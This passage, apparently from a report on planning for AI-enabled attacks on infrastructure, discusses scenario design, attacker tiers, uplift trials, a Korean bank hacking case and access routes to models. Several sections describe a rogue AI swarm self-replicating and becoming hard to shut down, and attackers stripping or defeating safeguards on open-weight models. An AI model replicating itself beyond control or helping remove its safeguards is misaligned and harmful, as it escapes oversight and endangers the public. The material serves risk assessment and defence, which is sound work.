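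The calculation also assumes that the attackers get one attempt at each stage. If they could try every stage twice, and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing each stage would rise from 0.7 to 0.91, and the chance of passing all six would rise to about 57%. That is too high for most real cases, because some failures, such as an arrest, end an attack, and a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. But an estimate that only multiplies six probabilities can be badly wrong in either direction, so planners should record whether they have allowed for correlation and repeated attempts.

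A small result doesn't mean the utility is safe, either. The 12% covers only one scenario, and there are many other ways to contaminate or cut off a water supply. It therefore makes sense to keep only the details that affect the response. The holiday weekend belongs in the scenario because fewer people are on call. Naming the group's political cause makes the scenario more vivid but less probable, and the crew would respond the same way without it.

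### The pandemic that Britain prepared for

In 2020, Covid-19 showed the danger of relying on one scenario. The 2017 public risk register had included an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population had symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. A separate entry for emerging infectious diseases assumed several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was an emerging disease, but it killed on the scale of the influenza scenario.

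The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy focused on coping with the consequences of a pandemic and included too little on preventing the spread. The inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios rather than rely on a single reasonable worst case for each risk.

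The influenza scenario was severe enough, since its upper figure of 750,000 deaths was well above Britain's eventual toll from Covid-19. It described the wrong kind of event, and a larger number would not have fixed that. Planners expected that nothing would stop the virus, so they had little reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts.

The scenarios in a set should therefore require different responses. At the water utility, the holiday attack tests how quickly the crew can take over by hand. In another scenario, the instruments might drift slightly over several weeks, so that nobody notices a problem. That would test independent sampling of the water, which the holiday attack hardly tests. An attack through shared software that disables ten utilities at once would test whether the region has enough tankers. Making the holiday attack more severe, say by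 cutting the six hours to two, would not reveal weaknesses in sampling or tanker supply.

The British method already partly allowed for this. The Cabinet Office allows extra scenarios for a risk when they would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning, and flooding has three. In the 2026 edition, the government plans for an unknown pathogen, "disease X", and gives it a 5 to 25% chance over five years. It still uses a single figure for how many people fall ill, half the population, with a note in the guide that the real percentage could be higher or lower. Planning for an unknown pathogen is better than assuming influenza, but a planner who read only that figure could repeat the old mistake.

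A set of scenarios can also grow too large. Each scenario takes staff time and needs its own drill, and a utility with thirty would probably practise none properly. Three or four scenarios that call for different responses should be more useful than ten variations on a single scenario.

### Deciding what belongs in the set

AI developers face this problem on a larger scale, because a general-purpose model could contribute to thousands of different harms. Meta set out four criteria in the 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, the policy that governed its most advanced models. An outcome had to be:

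- plausible, which meant that Meta could identify a causal path to it and define at least one threat scenario along the path that people could simulate;
- catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible effects;
- net new, so that the attacker could not already achieve it, at that scale or for that cost, with existing tools;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the effects at once or would have no feasible way to prevent them afterwards.

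The first criterion is the most useful to other planners. The holiday attack meets it, but "AI destroys the economy" fails because nobody can test that. With this criterion, planners can judge a scenario by whether somebody can describe the path and try out part of it, rather than by whether it feels plausible, as the bankers mistakenly did.

The other criteria suit a developer better than a utility. Meta had to decide what its own models might add to the danger, so it could reasonably leave out anything attackers could already do. The water utility has to survive those attacks too. The utility would also be unwise to drop the slow instrument drift just because the harm builds up over weeks and staff could reverse it if they noticed. And an attack that older tools already allow can become much more common when AI makes it easier, even if each attack is no worse than before.

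None of this produces a probability. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a way to get one. One group of people writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats. Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

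They want the narratives to be "thick", with plenty of detail about causes and about what might have stopped the disaster. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, since every added detail makes a story less likely. But the detail is partly there to help underwriters estimate damage. They can't do that for "a cyberattack on water", but they can begin to for a six-hour attack on a plant that serves 300,000 people. Vivid detail may also make the event seem more probable, as it did to the forecasters in 1982. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent of each other, which should help. A further check would be to have different underwriters estimate the probability of a bare version of the same event. If their estimate is lower than the one for the detailed version, at least one of the two is wrong.

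Underwriters also have no record of past claims from AI catastrophes to work from, as they normally would, so their estimates would be informed guesses. Still, a guess is easier to correct when it is written down with the reasons for it.

### Do catastrophe scenarios inflate the threat?

Some critics doubt that such scenarios are mainly about finding weaknesses. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios in October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

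The rehearsals concern a public and political revolt against the companies, and the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, the executives know regulation has no chance of passing now but want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. Such an exercise tests a company's political position more than anybody's defences.

Lawson (2026), who studies how people talk about cyber threats, argues in *The Day After 2* that Washington has heard the same story about cyber attacks for thirty years. In that story, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and politicians will act only after a disaster unless fear of the scenario persuades them first. He says journalists then treat the worry of serious people as evidence that the threat is real. Lawson calls these scenario exercises a kind of fiction that companies use to influence policy from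 outside government. He thinks they benefit whoever tells the story and often backfire.

Lawson's historical example is a 1990s "Day After" exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This is a good argument against reading the exercise as a forecast, but a weaker one against using it as a test. Lawson agrees that contingency planning is important, and says some researchers have made wargames more systematic.

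The suspicion about motives has some support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion and is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down. Karpf is still willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the company's calls for regulation have led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes proposed principles for AI legislation.

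One would expect that sequence, a warning in September and a legislative proposal in November, from either a company seeking an advantage or someone who sincerely believed the warning. Motive is therefore a good reason to check a scenario carefully, but one has to examine the scenario's assumptions to tell whether it is credible.

### The swarm that takes over the internet

Amodei's September essay, a response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, contains the most disputed of these scenarios. According to NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, he wrote of his "worry" that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was describing a swarm that misbehaves, not one that follows a criminal's orders,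 but the objections apply to both.

To take over the "entire" internet, an AI would have to compromise a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that this diversity is a defence, because there is "no single operating system to compromise". In Sabin's (2026) *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, asks what "take over" would mean in operational terms. A planner would have to ask the same question, because a drill needs a defined event.

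Computing power is a further obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once its owner has hijacked the machines, but a swarm needs AI models and the hardware to run them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the attackers use a commercial model, its provider can cut them off, and if they use an open one, they have to pay for the computing themselves.

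Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He objected mostly to the method, saying that people can invent any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their premises or explain how the concept would become reality.

Anthropic published some of that missing work in October. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), the company tested models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is medium-sized by current standards. They could do many of the individual tasks needed to copy themselves from machine to machine, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. As with the six conditions at the water plant, being good at each step is not enough. Models did replicate across a simplified test network, however. Anthropic suggested that they could get computing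 power by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices, which partly answers Lee's point about the leash. It also said that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, though he also called it an interesting technical paper. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but told Geo News that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

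The sceptics seem to be right about the scale, as the October experiments give little reason to think that a swarm could soon control every network on Earth. But the experiments and the essay's critics have done less to rule out a smaller attack. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an event "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel similarly told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The useful scenario for a water utility is one in which its own supplier is among those compromised. A reasonable worst case leaves out the takeover of the entire internet because it is highly unlikely.

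An exaggerated scenario can do harm by leading people to misread ordinary failures. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated on television a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible, although he said he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. People who have heard the same story many times may fit the next outage into it. At a water plant, the crew might then look for an intruder when the fault is a broken pump.

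### The cost of leaving a scenario out

The main reply to the critics is that planners have also done great harm by dismissing scenarios too early. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. Analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration had already listed a suicide hijacking as a possibility in 1999, but judged it unlikely because they assumed hijackers would want to negotiate the release of prisoners, which they could not do if they died. The commission wanted agencies to make the exercise of imagination routine, even bureaucratic, so that it would not depend on a single analyst's concern.

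Someone can use this argument to defend any scenario. The hijackings are memorable because they happened, but nobody keeps a list of the thousands of imagined attacks that planners were right to ignore. The argument justifies writing down an unlikely scenario and examining the reason for rejecting it, but not believing it or spending money on it before anyone has looked for a credible path.

OpenAI makes roughly this distinction. A spokesperson told Curi that the company works through a range of potential scenarios to help it prepare, and that these "are not treated as inevitable." That is a fair description of a stress test, but it is harder to reconcile with Curi's reporting that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable.

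An outsider can't tell from such a statement how the company uses its scenarios. It would help to know who wrote them, what assumptions they rest on, and whether any exercise has led the company to change its own safeguards as well as its message to Congress. A utility could reasonably ask for the same information before it adopts a scenario from a company that also sells AI security products.

A scenario with a date attached is a forecast, and people should score it as one. Amodei's six to twelve months run from March to September 2027. Even then the result may be unclear, because he wrote that a swarm could be *capable* of the takeover, and a year without a takeover would not show that he was wrong.

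## What skills and resources should planners give the attacker?

The water utility's staff now have several scenarios, but each depends on what the attackers can do. The staff left the rows for planning skills, software tools and cyber expertise blank in the IAEA's table because the answers depended on the AI model. Planners often start filling in such rows by sorting attackers into tiers, so that people in different organisations mean roughly the same thing by a "capable" attacker.

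### RAND's five tiers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on preventing the theft of trained AI models, defines five tiers called "operational capacity categories", OC1 to OC5. Each describes the people, money and time behind a single operation. RAND's researchers consulted experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

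| Tier | People | Budget | Time | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, broadly capable in security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
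| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

The steps between tiers are large. Moving from OC2 to OC3 changes the attacker from one person with $10,000 to ten people with $1 million. RAND describes the tiers as points on a continuum and acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers, who differ in several ways.

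OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access. RAND grouped the two because robust protection against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. A planner who writes "OC3" therefore needs to say whether they mean a syndicate or an insider.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even attackers in the lowest tier, OC1, could carry out several kinds of attack, mainly because those attacks depend on defenders' mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. If the water utility has made such mistakes, the attackers may hardly need AI.

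The budgets are less informative at the top of the scale. A state may spend very little to reuse a tool that would cost a newcomer $500,000, because the state has already paid to develop it. RAND found that experts agreed much more about the abilities of OC1 to OC3 than about those of OC4 and OC5, whose operations often stay secret. The utility can reasonably leave those two tiers to the government, much as nuclear regulators set a limit above which the state has the main responsibility.

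Other researchers have used the tiers as planning assumptions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns an OC1 amateur to one model of online fraud and a ten-person OC3 syndicate to another type of attack. It describes OC2 as one to three people, while RAND describes it as one. Because descriptions can differ, anyone who borrows a tier should include its numbers as well as its label.

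*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND uses numbers to describe the attackers, but its matching security levels require only that a system can "likely" stop them, without giving a probability. The water utility could avoid this vagueness by requiring the crew to take over in time in nine out of ten drills, for example.

### The attackers in company policies

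RAND's tiers describe people who break into computers, so they are little help with chemical or biological weapons. AI developers' safety policies cover both fields and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve developers described attackers in the policies they had published by 21 April 2026. The table gives some examples.

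| Developer and threshold | Field | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing |
| OpenAI, High | Chemical and biological weapons | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
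| OpenAI, Critical | Chemical and biological weapons | An expert |
| Amazon | Cyber | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyber offence |
| Microsoft, Critical | Cyber | A low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert |
| Magic | Cyber | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Cyber | None specified |

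In 2024, Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, gave one of the most complete descriptions of an attacker. Its attacker has the budget and time of an OC3 syndicate but the staff of OC1, so it doesn't fit any single RAND tier. AI makes that combination credible because the attacker can spend the $1 million on computing instead of on nine more people.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe the model, not its user. A model rated High removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can reach Critical, as Astra did, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given a broad goal. An attacker using a Critical model may therefore need little skill of their own.

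The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out attacks on their own. The members' policies generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although the forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to cause the greatest harm. An infrastructure planner who copied the thresholds could therefore leave strong attackers out of the stress test.

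Several companies also use vague wording. They ask whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the forum found no agreement on what that means. Zhang likewise criticizes labels such as "well-resourced" as vague. At least three of the twelve developers, including Nvidia, didn't describe an attacker. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have published very little about the attackers they consider, even though they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

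Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it easier to describe someone like Magic's undergraduate. But even three levels for each attribute would give 729 possible attackers, more than any utility can plan for. RAND's scale is better for sorting attackers initially, and planners can then adjust the attributes that AI is most likely to change.

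### Uplift compared with what?

To adjust those attributes, a planner has to estimate uplift, which is meaningful only against a stated baseline. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success with ordinary internet searches and a 7% chance with an AI model, the uplift is a factor of 1.4 (7 ÷ 5), or two percentage points. Recording both figures helps, because a 1.4-fold increase in a one-in-a-million chance would add almost nothing.

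Developers and researchers choose different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* measures how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Trials often compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. A developer could also compare its new model with the best one already available, to see how much danger the release would add.

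Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose five successive models each multiply the attacker's chance of success by 1.4. Each developer reports a modest uplift, but the attacker's chance is now 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times what it was before the first model. Measuring every model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, makes that growth visible.

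The water utility's staff can use a ratio from a trial only if they also know how capable the attackers would be without AI.

### Novices, experts and teams

"AI makes attackers more capable" could mean at least three things, and the utility would prepare for each differently.

The model might help a novice get past the first technical problem, where they would otherwise have given up. Planners may then have to put back groups they had dropped from the threat assessment for lack of skill.

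An AI model might speed up an expert who could already have done the work. Meta takes this view in its April 2026 policy, which compares a model with expert teams that would need a month or more to find the same things. In that case, the number of credible attackers stays about the same, but the utility may get less warning.

AI might instead let a team do more with the knowledge its members already have. Three people could do the work of thirty, or attack ten utilities at once. This would matter most for the tankers that the utility hopes to borrow from its neighbours, because the neighbours might need them too.

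Some arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success against any one utility. A model that raises its skill by a factor of 1.4 increases that to 7%. A model that leaves its skill unchanged but lets it attack ten utilities gives it a chance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or 40%, of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If all ten utilities run identical software, the attempts might succeed or fail together, and the team would have a 5% chance of disabling all ten and a 95% chance of disabling none.

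Many weak attackers can also matter more than a few strong ones. If ten skilled people each have a 5% chance of success in a given year and 1,000 novices each have a 0.01% chance, the skilled group would average 0.5 successes a year and the novices 0.1. If AI makes each novice ten times as likely to succeed, the novices' average rises to 1.0, twice that of the skilled group, even though each novice still has a 99.9% chance of failing. However, a skilled attacker's success might do far more damage, so planners can't use these totals alone to decide which group deserves more attention. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh help for many novices against help for one dangerous attacker.

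### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence concerns how much AI helps novices, and it comes mainly from biology. In an early study from 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams play attackers and plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The teams did not have to carry out their plans, and the models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

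Later written tests gave a very different result. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. That is a large uplift in answering questions, but an attacker also has to do physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that physical work in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the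 production of a virus. They worked alone, without instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so this comparison provides little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made people much less successful or more than twice as successful. By a rough calculation, a trial this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than half the time.

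Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This estimate favors the AI group, unlike the main result, because that group did better on four of the five tasks, even though slightly fewer of its members finished the core sequence.

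The AI group also tended to get further before failing. Its members had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at one of the core tasks about six days earlier on average. Someone with more than eight weeks might have turned that progress into success, but the trial could not test this.

The trial is relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold for biology because its participants resemble the attackers in both. Its statistical result is consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, and it applies to models from the summer of 2025, so it neither proves nor excludes uplift from current models. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers, and participants had trouble getting accurate help from them. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and users may have become better at prompting them. AI could therefore help novices more today than it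 did in the trial, but these results don't show how much more.

Some of the trial's conditions also made the task easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the researchers used models with their safety classifiers switched off. But participants worked without colleagues and had only eight weeks. The trial is a poor guide for CB-2 because it had no teams or experts.

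### Teams that already have experts

Evidence about stronger attackers comes mostly from developers' own assessments. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to show clearly that a model was below the next threshold.

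By June, Anthropic had gone further, saying in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A planner who checked only whether Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed would miss that the model could significantly help a well-resourced team.

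The June judgement is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results. The trial measured what novices could finish in a laboratory with older models, while Anthropic assessed how much a newer model would help well-resourced attackers. An expert team can recognise a wrong answer and already has the practical skills that the novices lacked, so it may gain more from the same model. But Anthropic was judging its own product, so planners can give its judgement less weight than an independent trial.

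Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Zhang asks whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred, and the answer depends on the attacker's time and money. A model that fails five times may be safe enough with an impatient amateur but useful to a team that can pay for another ninety-five attempts.

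### One suspect and nine banks

In cyber offence, planners can also learn from real attacks. Hackers have targeted at least nine South Korean banks since late September 2026, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack on it exposed the personal information of about 25,000 customers, and Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers.

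The American security company CrowdStrike published an analysis on 7 October linking the campaign to a single suspect in China. The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool that lets an AI model test computer systems for weaknesses. ARTEX ran mainly on a model from DeepSeek, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also used models from Zhipu AI and xAI through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said AI had enabled one person to attack many targets in a very short time, according to TRT Haber's *Güney Kore bankalarına yönelik siber saldırılarda yapay zeka ajanı kullanıldı*.

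The claim that one person carried out the attacks is still uncertain. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker seeking money, and could not definitively link the personal details it found to the attacker. The day after CrowdStrike's analysis came out, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that South Korean police were still considering whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

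If CrowdStrike is right, the case supports the assumption that AI can multiply what one attacker can do. RAND defines OC1 and OC2 by a single operation with one person on it, but this person apparently carried out several operations within a few weeks. The case doesn't show how much of that was uplift from AI, because nobody knows how many banks the same person would have reached with older tools.

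It also gives little reason to credit the attacker with deep expertise. The known breaches included a loan inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for staff, not only the banks' core systems. The attacker took data, which is very different from shutting down a bank or making a water plant unsafe. The attacker also asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data, and left records of the AI sessions in folders that anyone could open.

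Planners shouldn't count on such carelessness. Analysts could describe this campaign in detail largely because the attacker left those records exposed. Careful attackers leave less to find, so published cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are.

### Choosing a tier when the evidence is old

By October 2026, the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old, and the South Korean case was so recent that its basic facts were still unsettled. The water utility's staff can't wait for better evidence, because it will probably be out of date too. But they can separate what they know about the attackers from what they are assuming about AI.

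The staff start with the group as it would be without a model. Its three members have a few thousand dollars, which is more than OC1's budget and less than OC2's, but all three have less security expertise than the OC1 amateur. The staff then go through Zhang's six attributes and change only those a model could plausibly supply.

| Attribute | Without AI | Planning assumption with AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
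| Technical sophistication | Below OC1 | OC2 | A model can supply general skills |
| Knowledge of the plant | None | None, unless the scenario explains a source | A model is unlikely to know this site |
| Organisation | Three people | Three people who can do the work of a larger team | The South Korean case suggests this, but doesn't prove it |
| Infrastructure | Ordinary computers | The same, with some rented computing | The budget allows no more |
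| Money | A few thousand dollars | The same | A model doesn't supply money |
| Time | Several weeks | The same | The group's patience is unchanged |

The entry for technical sophistication goes beyond what the evidence in this section proves. To keep such decisions consistent, the staff could adopt a rule of assuming one tier above what the evidence supports whenever it comes from models older than those the group could now use. The one-tier step is arbitrary, as was the doubling of attack speed in the earlier rule. The rule should apply only to skills a model can provide, and only once for each piece of evidence. Reapplying it to the same evidence at every meeting would soon give the attacker the abilities of a state.

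Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI on their main measure, but that is poor evidence that AI will give little help to the group attacking the water plant. Their trial tested laboratory work, where hands-on skill limits what a novice can do with good advice. In a cyberattack, software can carry out many of the steps itself. The objection that this approach builds pessimism into the plan is still reasonable, because a planner who always assumes more than the evidence supports may waste money that could have repaired pipes.

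How much evidence the staff need also depends on how much they would lose by being wrong. Suppose that for $40,000 the utility can train its crew to take over by hand in less than six hours, and that this would help against both OC2 and OC3. The staff can approve the training without settling which tier the group belongs to. A separate control system for $2 million might be worth buying only if the attackers could match a syndicate of ten professionals. Before spending that much, the staff need much better evidence that three amateurs with a model could do so.

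## What access to AI should planners assume the attacker has?

The water utility's staff have so far assumed that the group downloads its AI model. To check that assumption, they go through the possible access routes and ask what each one gives the attackers, what it costs them and who could notice.

### Six routes to a capable model

A public service is the cheapest way to use one of the strongest models. Attackers pay for a subscription and need no special hardware, but the provider can see their requests, refuse them and close the account, so they have to stay unnoticed for as long as their work takes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company said it banned and reported accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen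 its safeguards.

A vetted-user programme gives approved organisations access to a model that the developer considers too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without human help. An attacker would have to pose as a legitimate organisation, which would be hard for a few people with a local grudge, or take over a real customer's account. Either would take time and leave records, and both the provider and the customer might notice.

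With an open-weight model, attackers can remove the safeguards and run as many copies as they can afford. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the cost of one long simulated attack using different models. The attack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $3,000, the attackers could pay for about 35 attempts with the closed models, 65 with GLM-5.2 or 2,500 with DeepSeek. AISI used advertised prices, so actual costs may differ.

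The developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy could transform much of the criminal economy, because attackers could run teams of hacking agents unobserved. Small groups may have less privacy than he suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill about 320 gigabytes of memory, so people with ordinary computers would have to rent machines. The rental company knows who pays, though it may never look at what its customers run.

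Attackers who steal a frontier model's weights can use the model with nobody monitoring them. They need the skill to break into a well-defended company and the computing power to run the model, which probably rules out anyone below a crime syndicate in RAND's tiers. The developer might notice the theft and warn others, but it could do little about the stolen copy. The water group could credibly have such a model only if somebody else had stolen and shared it.

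An insider at the developer could copy the weights or use an internal version without the usual safeguards. An insider at a vetted customer could lend outsiders an account. Either route costs little money, but the attackers have to find a willing insider, and colleagues or access logs might expose that person.

A state with its own AI developers doesn't need anyone else's permission to use AI. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release with open weights. A state might also have a better, unreleased model. Training such a model costs far more than any other route, and hardly anyone except a foreign intelligence service could detect its use. As with RAND's top two tiers, the utility can leave this attacker to the government.

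### Do the safeguards hold, partly hold or fail?

Once the staff have chosen a route, they have to decide what its safeguards will do. If they assume the safeguards hold, the attackers get no useful help from that model. Staff can defend this assumption for a named service with recently tested safeguards, as long as the attackers have no other way to get a similar model. The assumption should expire when the developer changes the model or a comparable one becomes available elsewhere.

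It is sensible to assume that safeguards will fail on a downloaded or stolen model, because the attacker controls the machine it runs on. AISI reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most or all simulated tests but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so outside confirmation of that contrast would be useful. A planner might also assume that safeguards will fail on a public service if the possible harm is catastrophic and the provider's claims can't be checked.

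In most other cases on a commercial service, safeguards partly hold, and planners can represent this as a delay and a chance of detection. Suppose the group needs 30 sessions with a model, and each session has a 5% chance of getting its account banned. If the chances are independent, the probability of finishing without a ban is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. But if the group can return under another name after each ban and loses three days each time, it faces an average of 1.5 bans and a delay of four and a half days. The staff therefore need to state whether a ban ends the attack or only slows it down. A ban is more likely to end the attack if the provider also reports the account to the police.

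### Assuming that the attacker will modify the model

In August 2025, OpenAI had to make assumptions about what access an attacker would have to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Developers had usually tested whether the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, but planners can learn little from such tests about a version that somebody has altered. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead acted as a capable attacker and trained the model further to stop it refusing and to make it better at biology and hacking.

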